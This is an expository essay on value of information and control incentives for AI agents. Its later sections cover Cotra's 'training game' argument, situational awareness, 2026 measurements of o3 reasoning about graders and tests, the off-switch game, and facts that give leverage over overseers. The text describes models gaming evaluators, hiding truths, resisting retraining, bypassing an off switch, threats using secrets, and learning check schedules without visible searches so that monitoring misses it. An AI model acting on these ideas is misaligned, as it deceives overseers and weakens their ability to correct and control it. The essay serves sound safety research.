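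Everitt and colleagues extend the fitness example to show that a system can benefit from knowing about something without benefiting from controlling it, and vice versa. Dirty gym clothes are evidence of exercise, so the system would benefit from knowing about them, but making them dirty would not make anyone fitter. If the system already knows exactly how the tracker's software works, it gains nothing from learning about the person who designed it. But it would have benefited from a better designer, because the step count would then be more accurate.

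Taking control of a source of information can destroy the information it provides. *The Value of Information and Control*, a textbook section, describes an agent that has to decide whether to report a fire and can first check for smoke. Its best expected utility is −22.6. If it could make or prevent smoke, but could no longer use smoke as a sign of fire, its best expected utility would fall to −23.2.

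The agent that wants approval would gain from controlling the check as well as from knowing about it, since without checks it could work carelessly and get 1. But it has no instrumental control incentive on the check, because its work does not affect whether anyone checks. It would have this incentive if careless work made a check more likely, but the check would then come after the decision, so the simple criterion for the value of information would no longer apply to the check.

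Designers can sometimes remove an incentive by changing what affects an agent's reward. *MONA* (2025) compares two ways of training an agent that acts in a series of steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent a control incentive on the current situation and every later one. The alternative, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, limits the incentive to the current step.

A system rewarded for correct predictions might try to make them come true, for example by announcing that a company will go bankrupt and frightening off its investors. Stuart Armstrong's proposal for removing this incentive, which Everitt and colleagues analyse, is to choose randomly between two modes. In one, people read the answer, but the reward is always zero. In the other, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later compares it with what happened to set the reward. The system therefore never earns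 anything by influencing events.

Knowing how the coin landed is worth nothing to this system, although the coin resembles the check on the work in the earlier example. The system should give its best prediction if a machine will score the answer, and it gets no reward for any answer if people will read it. The agent in the earlier example could gain by being careless when nobody was checking. This system would gain nothing from a careless answer, but it would also have no reason to be accurate if it knew people would read the answer.

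### More than one decision

When an agent makes several decisions, a fact can be worthless for one decision because the agent can use it in another. Suppose an agent earns 1 if its second choice matches a coin, and it can see the coin before each choice. Seeing the coin before the first choice adds nothing, because the agent can look at it before the second choice and match it then.

van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, extend the criterion to such cases. Their method looks for an arrow into a decision that carries no useful information about any utility the decision can affect, given what else the agent observes at that point, and removes it. Removing one arrow can make another useless, so the method repeats until no useless arrows are left. The order of removal makes no difference. They proved that an arrow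 from a chance node remains at the end if and only if some choice of probabilities and payoffs would give it positive value.

The result requires the diagram to be "soluble", which roughly means that when the agent makes a decision, it still has all the important information from earlier ones. The result covers an AI system that sees only the action a person suggests at each step. Under the criterion, these suggestions can have value because the system can learn from them what earns reward.

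The result does not cover an agent's memory of its own past decisions. An agent that planned its first choice in advance may not need to remember it. But if that choice depended on something the agent has since forgotten, remembering the choice can be valuable. In an example from Carey and colleagues, an agent sees how a coin landed before making its first choice, but sees only that choice before making its second. It earns 1 if the second choice matches the coin. The agent can use its first choice to record how the coin landed, so seeing that choice later is worth 0.5. A language-model agent does much the same when it writes itself a note at the end of one conversation and reads it in the next.

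Carey and colleagues proved that one condition in the most powerful existing test for forgetful agents is necessary, but not that all of them are. The test may therefore fail to rule out some facts that could never have value. When several agents respond to one another, even an open path can be misleading. Knowing a fact can lower an agent's expected utility if others know that the agent knows it, as Ben's knowledge of the full drawer did.

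### Putting facts in order

A diagram can shorten the list of facts that might be worth having, but ranking those that remain requires numbers. A fact helps only when it changes the agent's choice, so its value is the probability that it will do so multiplied by the average gain when it does. The agent that wants approval has a 0.5 probability of learning that nobody is checking, in which case it gains 0.3 by switching to careless work. Finding out whether anyone is checking is therefore worth 0.15, as before.

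Changing the probability of a check changes both numbers. If checks are rare, the agent works carelessly by default, and a warning of a check saves it 0.7. If they are common, it works carefully by default and gains 0.3 by learning that there won't be one. Knowing whether there will be a check is worth 0.035 when the probability is 5% and 0.015 when it is 95%. It is worth the most, 0.21, when the probability is 30% and an uninformed agent is indifferent between the two ways of working.

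*Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* (Boutilier, 2013) applies the same reasoning to a traveller who plans to go from A to C through B, when the road from B to C may be closed. The value of checking the road at B is the probability that it is closed, multiplied by the difference in value between taking the best detour from B and discovering the closure only on reaching it.

Suppose a road has a 0.2 probability of being closed, and a detour is worth 90 if the traveller starts it at A, 60 if at B, and 40 if after reaching the closure. Checking at A is then worth 0.2 × 50 = 10, while checking at B is worth 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the traveller is going to check at B anyway, also checking at A adds only 6. But a later check can be better if the obstacle is a traffic jam that may clear in the next few hours, because conditions may change between the check at A and the traveller's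 arrival.

A fact can also help with more than one decision. In the textbook's fire example, knowing whether someone has tampered with the alarm is worth 1.3 if the agent learns it just before deciding whether to report a fire. It is worth 1.7 if the agent learns it early enough to also use it in deciding whether to check for smoke.

When the same decision will be made for many people, health economists multiply the value of information per person by the number of people affected. *Expected Value of Sample Information*, a paper on designing clinical trials, calculates that number by multiplying the people affected each year by the number of years. *Does directly administered antiretroviral therapy represent good value for money*, a study of HIV treatment in sub-Saharan Africa, estimates the relevant population at 1.6 million. For that population, information worth $1 per patient would justify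 spending up to $1.6 million on research.

These considerations give a rough rule for comparing facts:

net value ≈ (probability of changing the choice) × (average gain from changing it) × (number of decisions it serves) − (cost of finding out).

The figures below are for an imaginary agent that wants approval and has many similar tasks to do.

| Fact | Probability of a change | Average gain | Decisions served | Cost | Net value |
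|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether someone will check today's task | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| How the checker chooses which tasks to check | 0.5 | 0.3 | 40 | 2 | 4 |
| Whether the only backup is damaged | 0.01 | 50 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Which of two similar fonts the client prefers | 0.5 | 0.01 | 40 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

Learning the checker's method takes 40 times as much effort as learning the plan for today's task, but it comes first because the agent can reuse it. The condition of the backup comes second, although knowing it will almost certainly make no difference. Knowing the client's taste in fonts would change half of the agent's choices, but it isn't worth asking about.

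The multiplication assumes that the decisions are alike and that the fact stays true. If the checker changes method after ten tasks, knowing the old method is worth 1.5, which is no longer enough to justify learning it. The rule also ranks facts one at a time, so it can miss facts that are useful only together, such as the two clues to the hidden coin.

Applying the rule requires knowing what the agent wants, but we can put an upper limit on the gain without knowing this. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) divide the best expected payoff with some information by the best without it, and find the largest ratio that any non-negative payoffs could produce. In their example, someone is deciding whether to buy a used car that is equally likely to be good or bad. An inspection that reveals which it is can at most double the buyer's expected payoff.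 Seeing the coin before calling it reaches this limit, while knowing about the check raises the approval-seeking agent's payoff only from 0.7 to 0.85, a factor of about 1.2.

The largest ratio can be very hard to calculate. Berker and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for perfect information, which means that nobody knows a method that is always fast. The calculation becomes manageable if, at each choice, there are only a few situations the agent can't tell apart. A low largest ratio would be useful to someone who doesn't yet know an agent's goals but has to decide what it may see, because the extra information could not raise the agent's expected payoff by more than that factor.

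## Facts about overseers, training, resources and leverage

The imaginary agent that wanted approval gained most from learning how its checker chose which tasks to check. Two works from 2022 argued that capable AI systems would come to understand their overseers, the people or systems that can check, correct, retrain or stop them, in a similar way, and that training would push them to use this knowledge. Similar reasoning applies to facts about resources, such as where to get computing power, and to facts that give leverage, such as what another party fears.

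### The argument about Alex

In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Cotra imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate what people do at a computer. Magma then uses reinforcement learning to train it on a wide range of tasks, such as writing software, playing games and giving business advice. Some of the reward comes from automatic scores, but much of it depends on what human evaluators think of the work.

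Cotra assumes that Magma tries to build the most powerful model it can, that this kind of training is enough to produce a model that can do frontier research, and that Magma takes only basic safety measures, such as penalising the bad behaviour it notices. She adopts the first and third assumptions to see what would happen without special precautions, and does not claim that they are true. She calls the exact scenario very unlikely, but doubts that a more realistic version would change her main conclusions.

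The part of her argument that concerns knowledge has five steps.

1. Alex's reward depends on what its evaluators believe about its work, so they can't penalise a fault they don't notice.
2. Evaluators make predictable mistakes. They may reward a false answer because they think it is true, or prefer a quick fix that causes trouble later.
3. A model that understands its evaluators can tell when the work they will rate highest differs from the work they would want if they knew more.
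4. Alex would understand its evaluators, because its training is full of information about them.
5. Training strengthens whatever earns more reward, so it would push Alex to act on this understanding. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

To illustrate the second step, Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably get more reward by hiding the fact.

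For a simpler case, suppose Alex answers factual questions and always knows the truth, while its evaluator believes something false about one question in five. If Alex can't tell which questions those are, it should give the true answer every time, which earns an average reward of 0.8. If Alex knows what the evaluator believes, it can earn 1 by repeating those beliefs. Knowing them is worth 0.2 per question to an agent that wants reward. An agent that wants only to tell the truth would give the same answers either way, although it might explain itself more fully when it expected disbelief.

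Cotra thinks ordinary safety measures would change which information is useful to Alex, but Alex would still gain from having it. If Magma hires more thoughtful evaluators, Alex gains by understanding them instead. If Magma creates situations to tempt Alex into misbehaving, Alex gains by working out how likely each one is to be a test. In her view, honesty could at best do as well as playing the training game, and only if training never included a case where Alex could see that dishonesty would earn more reward.

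She also draws a much stronger conclusion. She argues that once Magma had deployed many copies of Alex and people could no longer follow what the copies were doing, Alex would probably try to take control, either to secure its reward or to pursue some other ambitious aim. This conclusion depends on Alex having such an aim and enough power to act on it, but the claim that understanding one's evaluators is useful during training does not.

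### What a model gains from knowing its situation

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) makes a similar argument and ties its steps to machine learning experiments. Both works use the term "situational awareness" for an AI system's knowledge of what it is, how its developers trained it and its circumstances. Researchers can test for this knowledge, which comes in degrees and does not imply consciousness. A character in a video game has none, while a dog may know that it is safer to steal food when nobody is looking. Cotra expects Alex to understand its position at least as well as a young lawyer who knows that drinking with colleagues after work affects who becomes a partner.

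Ngo and colleagues emphasise a model's ability to apply general knowledge to itself. A model may have read that language models have knowledge cutoffs, but it has to recognise that it has one before it will search for recent news instead of relying on memory. They give three ordinary ways such knowledge would raise a model's reward. A model that knows what it knows can say how confident it is in an answer. A model that understands what people want from AI systems, and how those systems commonly fail, can follow requests better. A model that knows its own abilities can better choose a plan it can carry out. For example, an agent that knows it makes slips in long sums can write a short program to do them.

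Almost every agent has to make decisions like these, whatever its final goal. For example, a machine that counts grains of sand and one that calculates pi both need to know how reliable their arithmetic is. Facts about an agent's own abilities are therefore strong candidates for convergent value, though they are useless to an agent that would choose the same plan whatever the facts were.

A system that knows how people supervise it could also exploit their mistakes only when they are unlikely to notice. Ngo and colleagues describe a system that was trained with human feedback to grab a ball with a claw. It learned instead to put the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like grabbing. It didn't need to know anything about its judges, because it found the trick by chance and training reinforced it. A system that knew where the camera was could work out such a trick in advance.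 People can penalise the tricks they catch, but Ngo and colleagues warn that this may teach a system to use subtler ones.

### How far ahead the agent looks

An agent with only short tasks has little use for some of these facts. Ngo and colleagues explain why, using the example of a system whose goal conflicts with what its trainers reward. The trainers' methods will change that goal if the system acts on it during training, but if the system does what they reward, it keeps its goal and can act on it later.

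Suppose acting on its goal now is worth 1 unit to the system, and it will have ten similar opportunities later. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to being in training. If it is in training and acts now, it will lose all ten later opportunities.

| | In training | Not in training | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on its goal now | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Do what trainers reward now | 10 | 10 | 10 |

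Without more information, the system should do what its trainers reward. If it can find out whether it is in training, it will get 10 or 11, an average of 10.5, so finding out is worth 0.5. A system that cares only about the present step would act on its goal whatever it learned, so finding out would be worth nothing to it.

The value of knowing who can switch an agent off also depends on how long the agent's task takes. Ngo and colleagues quote Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", but they add that survival helps a coffee-fetching agent only until it has fetched the coffee. Such an agent might gain from knowing that someone will cut the power in five minutes, but not from knowing that someone plans to cut it next year.

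The objection is weaker for facts about the current evaluator. Magma trains Alex to maximise its reward within a single task, and knowing what the evaluator believes helps with that even if Alex doesn't care what happens after the task. Developers also have commercial reasons to train agents on longer tasks. Ngo and colleagues expect work such as scientific research or running a large organisation to encourage longer-term goals.

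### Evidence since 2022

When Cotra was writing, GPT-3 could identify itself as a language model but could not reliably describe its design and training. Ngo and colleagues later found that an early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of difficult questions on these topics. Their test did not measure whether the model would use this information without being asked about it.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported on copies of its o3 model saved at successive stages of reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. As training went on, the model reasoned more about grading and oversight that were not part of the task's story. In alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of cases in which it remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

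How much the model reasoned about evaluation depended on what it stood to gain. In one test, it learned that scoring above a certain level would prevent its release, and this reasoning increased over training. There was no such increase when scoring below that level would prevent release. The value-of-information argument predicts this difference, because a model pursuing both a good score and its own release doesn't have to choose between them in the second version. An online comment on the report, *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, suggests a rule of thumb of asking when thinking about feedback would help a model trained only on tasks rewarded for their results. Such thinking would not help much when a user has explicitly permitted an action, such as deleting a folder, because the model can just do it.

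Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether a model's beliefs about a grader change what it does. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy then wrote comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the "grader gap" would be 50 percentage points. The gap would be negative for a model that followed the leadership and about zero for one that ignored both.

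The gap tended to grow from early to late copies of o3 during a period of capabilities training, again without safety training. The gaps stayed small when the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. The researchers also checked the method on another OpenAI model, using a version that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks. The gap was 86 points for this version and 33 for the unmodified model.

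Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. Beliefs about what graders reward affected whether the late copy kept its promise far more than they affected the early copy's behaviour. This is good evidence for the last step of Cotra's argument, at least for that model at that stage. The experiment shows that the model would use a fact about its grader, but because the researchers put the beliefs into the model themselves, it doesn't show that the model would look for such facts.

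*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) says that the danger of models gaming their training is no longer only theoretical. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* concludes that models from around late 2024 could adopt such strategies more easily than first expected.

There is also contrary evidence. In one OpenAI test, the model fills out a private survey about the upgrades it wants, then has to send a copy to a safety board that may refuse upgrades to a model that seems to seek power. Over training, the model reasoned more about whether anyone would compare the copy with the original, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started. In ordinary use, OpenAI confirmed reasoning about oversight in only about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding agent, Codex, and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

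Later training had mixed effects. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, the share of cases with such reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the late capabilities stage and release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test with an impossible programming task, the share of cases with such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the first result came from better motives or from the model no longer writing down its reasoning.

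There is also a dispute about what the behaviour means. Training can reward an action without creating a desire for reward, just as someone can know which drug would give them the most pleasure and not want to take it. A critic in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* thinks that Anthropic's Opus models are acting on an overpowering urge rather than trying to satisfy a judge. One reply cites Højmark and colleagues, who found that o3's behaviour changed with its beliefs about the grader. This makes a fixed urge less plausible for o3, but they did not test Opus.

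### Knowledge that arrives without a search

Models learn much of what they know about themselves without any effort, as Cotra notes. She expects evaluators to teach Alex that it is a machine learning model, because that would make it a better assistant. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in March 2023, she gives the example of a model that can tell users its knowledge cutoff.

The interviewer read Cotra an objection from the blogger ArtirKel, who thought that knowing about the world in general was very different from inferring that one is an agent in training. ArtirKel could imagine a system that did science and engineering without any concept of itself. Cotra agreed that developers could build such a system if they deliberately kept some knowledge from it, but she thought they probably wouldn't, because that would be harder and a model that knows its situation is more useful.

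This reply supports the prediction that models will have situational awareness, but it weakens the case that they will seek it. A model gains nothing by looking up a fact that is already in its weights or instructions. However, developers mostly supply general facts, such as who made the model and when its training data ends. An agent might still want to know particular facts, such as whether anyone will read today's log or which tests will run on its code. The argument for seeking knowledge about overseers therefore applies mainly to these particular facts.

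### The same facts in the hands of a helper

An agent that wants to help people also needs to know what they are trying to achieve, which instructions matter most to them and when they want it to stop and ask. Even knowing what they fail to notice can be useful to it.

Suppose an agent has written a two-part report and has time to recheck one part. Each part has a 0.2 probability of containing an error that would cause a loss of 10 units if it reached the client. A human reviewer will correct any error in one part but won't read the other, and the agent doesn't know which part the reviewer will read. If the agent rechecks a part at random, there is a 0.5 probability that it picks the one the reviewer will read and leaves the other unchecked, so the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1 unit. If it knows which part the reviewer will skip, it can recheck that part and avoid the loss, so knowing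 this is worth 1 unit.

Now suppose the agent cares only about its reputation with the reviewer, and loses 10 units for each error the reviewer finds. Knowing what the reviewer will read is worth 1 unit to this agent too, but it will recheck only that part. An overseer who wants the first agent to do well has a reason to tell it which part the reviewer will skip, but telling the second agent would leave any errors in that part uncorrected.

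An agent can also lose something if its overseers see it looking for information. Learning whether anyone would check a single task was worth 0.15 to the approval-seeking agent described earlier. Suppose its overseers will take away access worth 3 units if they notice it searching for the schedule of checks. The search is then worthwhile only if the chance that they notice is below 5%. The helpful agent can often avoid this loss by asking the reviewer openly. An agent can also avoid it by inferring the answer from documents it already has, which leaves no search in the log. Monitoring searches therefore deters agents from searching visibly more than it prevents them from learning the answer.

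### When the AI and the human know different things

An AI that wants exactly what its user wants may still behave differently depending on what each of them knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) model an assistant that can act at once, which bypasses its off switch, shut itself down, or ask the human, who then lets it act or turns it off. They drop the assumption, made in earlier work, that the human knows everything the AI knows. Under that assumption, an assistant that shares a rational human's goals has no reason to avoid shutdown.

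In the paper's main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1 or 2 of an operating system, and the assistant has code that works on only one of them. She knows which version she has, and the assistant knows which version the code works on. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what running the code is worth to both of them. Not running it is worth 0.

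| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she can use only her own version to decide. She should refuse when she has version 1, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree when she has version 2, where it is worth 2. Their average payoff is then 1. If the assistant instead runs code for version 1 without asking and asks only about code for version 2, and she answers the same way as before, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. No other plan does as well, so an assistant that shares her goal should sometimes bypass the off switch, even though she is perfectly rational.

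If she could also see which version the code suits, the assistant could ask her every time and the average would be 2. The average would also be 2 if the assistant could see which version her computer runs, and it would never need to ask. The missing fact is worth 0.25 to them either way, but she makes every decision in the first case and the assistant does in the second.

Garber and colleagues prove that giving either party more information never lowers the payoff from their best joint plan, which extends Good's theorem to this kind of partnership. Letting them send more messages never lowers it either. But neither change necessarily makes the assistant defer more. In a variant of the example, the human at first sees only the first digit of her version number, and the assistant should always ask. Once she sees the full number, their best average payoff rises from 1 to about 1.33, but the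 assistant should now run one kind of code without asking.

Limited communication can also reduce deference. The table below adapts one of their examples, with some payoffs changed to avoid ties. The assistant knows whether it has program X, Y or Z, and the human knows which of four computers she is using. All twelve combinations are equally likely.

| | Program X | Program Y | Program Z |
|---|---|---|---|
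| Computer 1 | 5 | −10 | −2 |
| Computer 2 | −10 | 5 | −2 |
| Computer 3 | −10 | −10 | 3 |
| Computer 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the assistant can send no message beyond the question itself, it should always ask, and she should agree only on computer 4. Their average payoff is then 2.5. If it can attach one of two labels to its question, it should use them to tell her whether the program is X or Y, and run Z without asking. She can then allow X on computers 1 and 4 and Y on computers 2 and 4, which raises the average to 3.25. If the assistant asked about all three programs, two would have to share a label, and the average would be at most about 3.17. With a third label, it should always ask again, for an average of about 3.58. Garber and colleagues show that in examples of this type, allowing one more possible message can take the assistant from always asking to almost never asking.

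Giving the human more information is guaranteed not to lower the joint payoff only if she infers something from the fact that the assistant has asked. If she doesn't, more information can lower the payoff, and the assistant could do better by keeping her less informed. Even if she does draw the inference, telling her more can make the assistant defer to her less. The model assumes that asking does not lower the payoff, that there is only one decision and that the two share the same payoff. In practice, a payoff can easily leave out something the human cares about, such as having the final say, so she might reject a plan that maximises it.

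### Where to find resources

Ngo and colleagues, like Omohundro, expect resources to help with many final goals. Knowing where to get them can change which supplier an agent uses, which skills it learns, whether it asks for access to a system and which projects it attempts. The value of that knowledge depends on whether the agent can use more resources than it already has.

Suppose an agent can afford 100 hours of computing from its usual supplier, and another supplier charges half as much. Finding the second supplier would let an agent that calculates digits of pi run for 200 hours instead of 100. An agent with a single 80-hour job could finish it with either supplier, so finding the cheaper one would help only if the agent had some use for the money it saved.

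This knowledge can also lose its value when others have it. Suppose a university leaves 100 hours of computing free for anyone who asks, and the agents that know about it divide the hours equally. Finding out takes effort worth 20 hours of computing. If only one agent knows, it gains a net 80 hours. With three informed rivals it gains 5, and with five it loses about 3. If the university sold the time to the highest bidder instead, informed rivals would push up the price until there was little left to gain.

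Skills are different, because one agent can learn a faster way to sort data without stopping others from learning it too. But a skill can lose its value in a contest if rivals also learn it, since an agent then needs to be better than they are. Ngo and colleagues make a similar point about military power, which one side can gain only at another's expense. Copies of an agent that share a final goal are not rivals in this sense, and they would usually gain by telling one another what they had found.

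An agent may learn of a resource it has no permission to use. A leaked password, for example, gives extra computing power only to an agent willing to use it, though an agent that respects its access limits may still want to know about the leak so that it can report it. Ngo and colleagues also point out that many tasks involve acquiring resources, so training might reinforce resource acquisition until it became a goal in its own right. An agent with that goal could keep looking for resources after its task no longer needed any.

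### What other people want, fear or hide

Knowing another party's position gives an agent bargaining power if it lets the agent make a better offer. Suppose an agent wants to rent some computers that are worth 100 to it. The owner's minimum price is either 40 or 80, which the agent thinks are equally likely, and the agent can make only one offer. Offering 40 has an even chance of gaining 60, for an average gain of 30, while offering 80 always gains 20, so the agent should offer 40. If it learned the owner's minimum first, it would gain either 60 or 20, for an average of 40, so learning the minimum is worth 10.

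The owner loses nothing here, because the agent would have offered 40 anyway, and the information lets it reach a deal with an owner who would otherwise have refused. But if the probability that the owner would accept 40 is only 0.1, the uninformed agent should offer 80, and learning the owner's minimum is worth 4. This gain comes entirely from an owner who would accept 40 but would otherwise have received 80.

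In either case the fact is useless if the owner charges a fixed price, since the agent can only accept or refuse it, or if the agent can get equally good computers elsewhere for 40. But knowing what someone wants can help in other ways. If the owner wants her data cleaned up, the agent could offer to do that in exchange for the computers, and both might be better off.

Knowledge of what someone fears or hides can support a threat only if she has something the agent wants. She must also believe that the agent will carry out the threat if she refuses, and that it won't if she agrees. Suppose publishing a secret would harm her by 30 units, and the agent demands a concession that would harm her by 10. If publishing would also harm the agent by 5, through lost trust, and bring it no benefit, she may reasonably expect it to back down. Even if she believes the threat, she may refuse because she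 can't check that the agent has deleted its copy, and it could demand the same again next week. She could also remove the threat by revealing the secret herself.

An agent might look for leverage over its overseers in particular, because they can change its goals or stop it. Ngo and colleagues list persuading other agents, by manipulation or by forming coalitions, as useful for many goals. Cotra expects attention to people's biases to raise Alex's reward. Researchers have tested language models with planted secrets about their overseers, but an agent can learn general facts about people, such as that they like praise, without reading an overseer's private messages. If an overseer would grant a reasonable request, the agent can simply ask, and private facts about her would not help. If the agent cares about her privacy, or if she is likely to notice, it also has a reason not to look for them.

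### Which facts come first

Some rankings of facts by their value to an agent hold for every final goal. Hosiasson's result implies that if learning one fact also settles a second, the first is worth at least as much as the second, provided both are free and nobody reacts to what the agent learns. A fact the agent can't act on is never worth more than one it can use. Most comparisons between kinds of fact don't hold as generally, which is consistent with Tarsney's proof that no complete ranking of situations holds for all goals.

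| Comparison | Does one rank first for every goal? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The full schedule of checks, or whether there is a check today | Yes, the schedule is never worth less | It includes the answer about today |
| A supplier the agent can use, or one it can do nothing about | Yes, the usable supplier is never worth less | The other can't change any choice |
| What an overseer wants, or what she notices | No | A helper usually needs the first more, and an approval-seeker the second |
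| The agent's own abilities, or who can retrain it | No | Abilities matter in most tasks, but retraining may matter more to an agent with a long-term goal |
| Where to get general computing power, or one special tool | No | Computing power serves more goals, but the sand machine may need a better sieve |
| Where to buy a resource, or what its owner wants | No | It depends on whether the resource is for sale and whether the price is open to negotiation |

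Facts about an agent's own abilities and tools come closest to being a priority for every agent, because even a short, harmless task involves choosing a plan that will work. Facts about retraining and shutdown matter more the further an agent's goals extend into the future. Facts about leverage tend to matter less to an agent that can get what it needs by asking or paying, but they can matter most to one whose plans a single person can block.

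## How people and language models choose what to find out

An agent that followed the value-of-information formula would look something up only if the answer might improve its choice by enough to justify the time or money spent. People often break this rule by paying for news they can't use and turning down free news that would help them. Language models also break it, for instance by asking about details that don't affect their plans.

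### Usefulness, feeling and understanding

Sharot and Sunstein (2020), in *How people decide what they want to know*, propose that people consider how information will affect what they do, how they feel and what they understand. The formula covers only the first of these. A student who thinks she did well in an exam may want to see her mark because it will please her, even though the exam is over. Someone who often thinks about dogs may want to know whether they are related to wolves, to understand them better. Feelings can also make people prefer not to know, as when a student expects to have failed.

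In *Individual differences in information-seeking*, Kelly and Sharot (2021) tested the theory in five studies with 543 people. The analysis of the first study covers 80 people, who imagined that friends and family had rated them on 40 traits, such as "intelligent" and "unreliable". For each trait, participants said how much they wanted to see the rating, how useful it would be, and how they would feel if they saw it or didn't. They also said how often they thought about the trait, a rough measure of the motive to understand.

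Each motive predicted what people wanted to know, even after allowing for the other two. Usefulness was clearly the strongest motive for only 20% of participants, compared with about 28% for feelings and about 26% for frequency of thought. The rest had no dominant motive. However, participants were only stating wishes about imaginary ratings, and they didn't have to give anything up to see one.

### Paying for useless news

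In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) measured how much people would pay for information they could not use. Forty participants played a lottery with equal chances of winning 20 cents or nothing. While they waited for each result, five cards turned over one by one. A player could choose cards whose majority colour showed whether she had won, or cards whose colours meant nothing. Her choice could not change the result, which she would learn at the end of the wait anyway. The informative cards cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which she paid only if she won. At 5 cents, choosing them lowered her expected winnings from 10 cents to 7.5.

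Someone who cared only about money would be indifferent to the informative cards when they were free and would never pay for them. Participants chose these cards more than half the time when they were free, and still chose them sometimes at each higher price. Overall, participants chose the informative cards on 44% of trials and gave up 2.9% of the money they could have won. A model in which people dislike waiting in uncertainty fitted 37 of the 40 participants better than one in which they care only about money.

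In *When knowledge hurts*, Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023) offered people information in exchange for pain instead of money. Forty people saw the two possible prizes from a coin flip and could accept a hot stimulus on the forearm to learn which side of the coin paid which prize. They kept their winnings either way, but if they refused, they did not find out how much that flip had won them. They accepted even the strongest pain nearly half the time. Some animals make similar choices. Monkeys, for example, will give up part of an expected reward to learn its size in advance.

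Decision theory can accommodate this behaviour. If someone dislikes uncertainty, ending it is one of her final goals, and the relief counts towards her utility. But a theorist could explain any purchase by adding such a goal afterwards, so the added goal should also predict something new. Bennett and colleagues reasoned that a lasting dislike of uncertainty would keep a person's demand for information stable. Consistent with this prediction, participants' choices did not change significantly over seven blocks of trials.

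Some apparent curiosity has a practical purpose. *An energizing role for motivation in information-seeking*, a study from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, found that people generally pursued information that was useful to them, even in situations where earlier researchers had attributed the behavior to curiosity. A fact that looks useless to an experimenter may serve a goal the experimenter hasn't thought of. That explanation is less convincing for the lottery, where the result was the same whatever the player learned.

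### Turning down free news

In *Information Avoidance*, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) review cases in which people prefer not to know. They call avoidance "active" only if someone knows the information is available and would avoid it even if it were free. A patient who skips an expensive test may just be saving money, so the clearest evidence comes from people who give something up to stay ignorant.

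In one experiment, participants could get tested for two incurable herpes viruses. Five percent gave up $10 to avoid the result for the first virus, and 16 percent did so for the second, which is sexually transmitted and which most participants thought more serious. More people avoided the more threatening result, even though it could have helped them protect a partner.

Uncollected test results are weaker evidence. In a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV, 18% of those who had taken a test never went back for the result. Of those who didn't go back, 23% said they were afraid of the result, which is about 4% of everyone who took the test. Investors look at their portfolios less when the market is down. When it is up, they are more likely to log in several times over a weekend, although the market is closed and there is nothing new to see.

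Golman and colleagues do not think avoiding information is always a mistake. Someone with a high risk of a genetic disease may live happily for years without knowing whether she has it. An investor who stops checking her portfolio when the market falls may also avoid selling in a panic.

### Machines that seek surprise

Developers can give a machine curiosity as a final goal. In reinforcement learning, a machine that gets a reward only at the end of a long maze may never reach the end by chance, so developers sometimes add a small reward for every surprise. The machine predicts what it will observe next, and this added reward grows with its prediction error. One measure of surprise is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the machine assigned to what it observed. An observation it assigned probability 1 has a surprise of 0 bits, and the result of a fair coin toss has a surprise of 1 bit.

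Suppose a machine is rewarded only for gaining information. It can open ten drawers, each equally likely to hold a key or a coin, or watch a light that flickers at random. Opening a drawer provides 1 bit the first time and nothing afterwards, because its contents are then known. The light provides 1 bit at every flicker. Once the machine has opened all the drawers, it will only watch the light. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, because a television showing static would have the same effect.

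A reward for information gain avoids this problem in principle, because the machine is rewarded for reducing its uncertainty about how the world works, and watching randomness it already understands does not reduce that uncertainty. If the machine initially treats every frequency at which the light could come on as equally likely, its first observation of the light provides about 0.28 bits of information on average. After 100 observations, with the light on in half of them, the next provides only about 0.007 bits. The exact gain is hard to calculate for a large neural network, so developers have to approximate it.

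Neither reward measures how useful information is. For the imaginary agent described earlier, knowing whether its only backup was damaged was worth more than knowing which of two fonts its client preferred. But learning about the backup provides only about 0.08 bits of information, because damage is so unlikely, while learning about the font provides 1 bit if the two fonts are equally likely. A machine rewarded for information gain would therefore ask about the font. It would also keep investigating after no further fact could improve its choices, whereas an agent that wants facts only as a means to its goals would stop.

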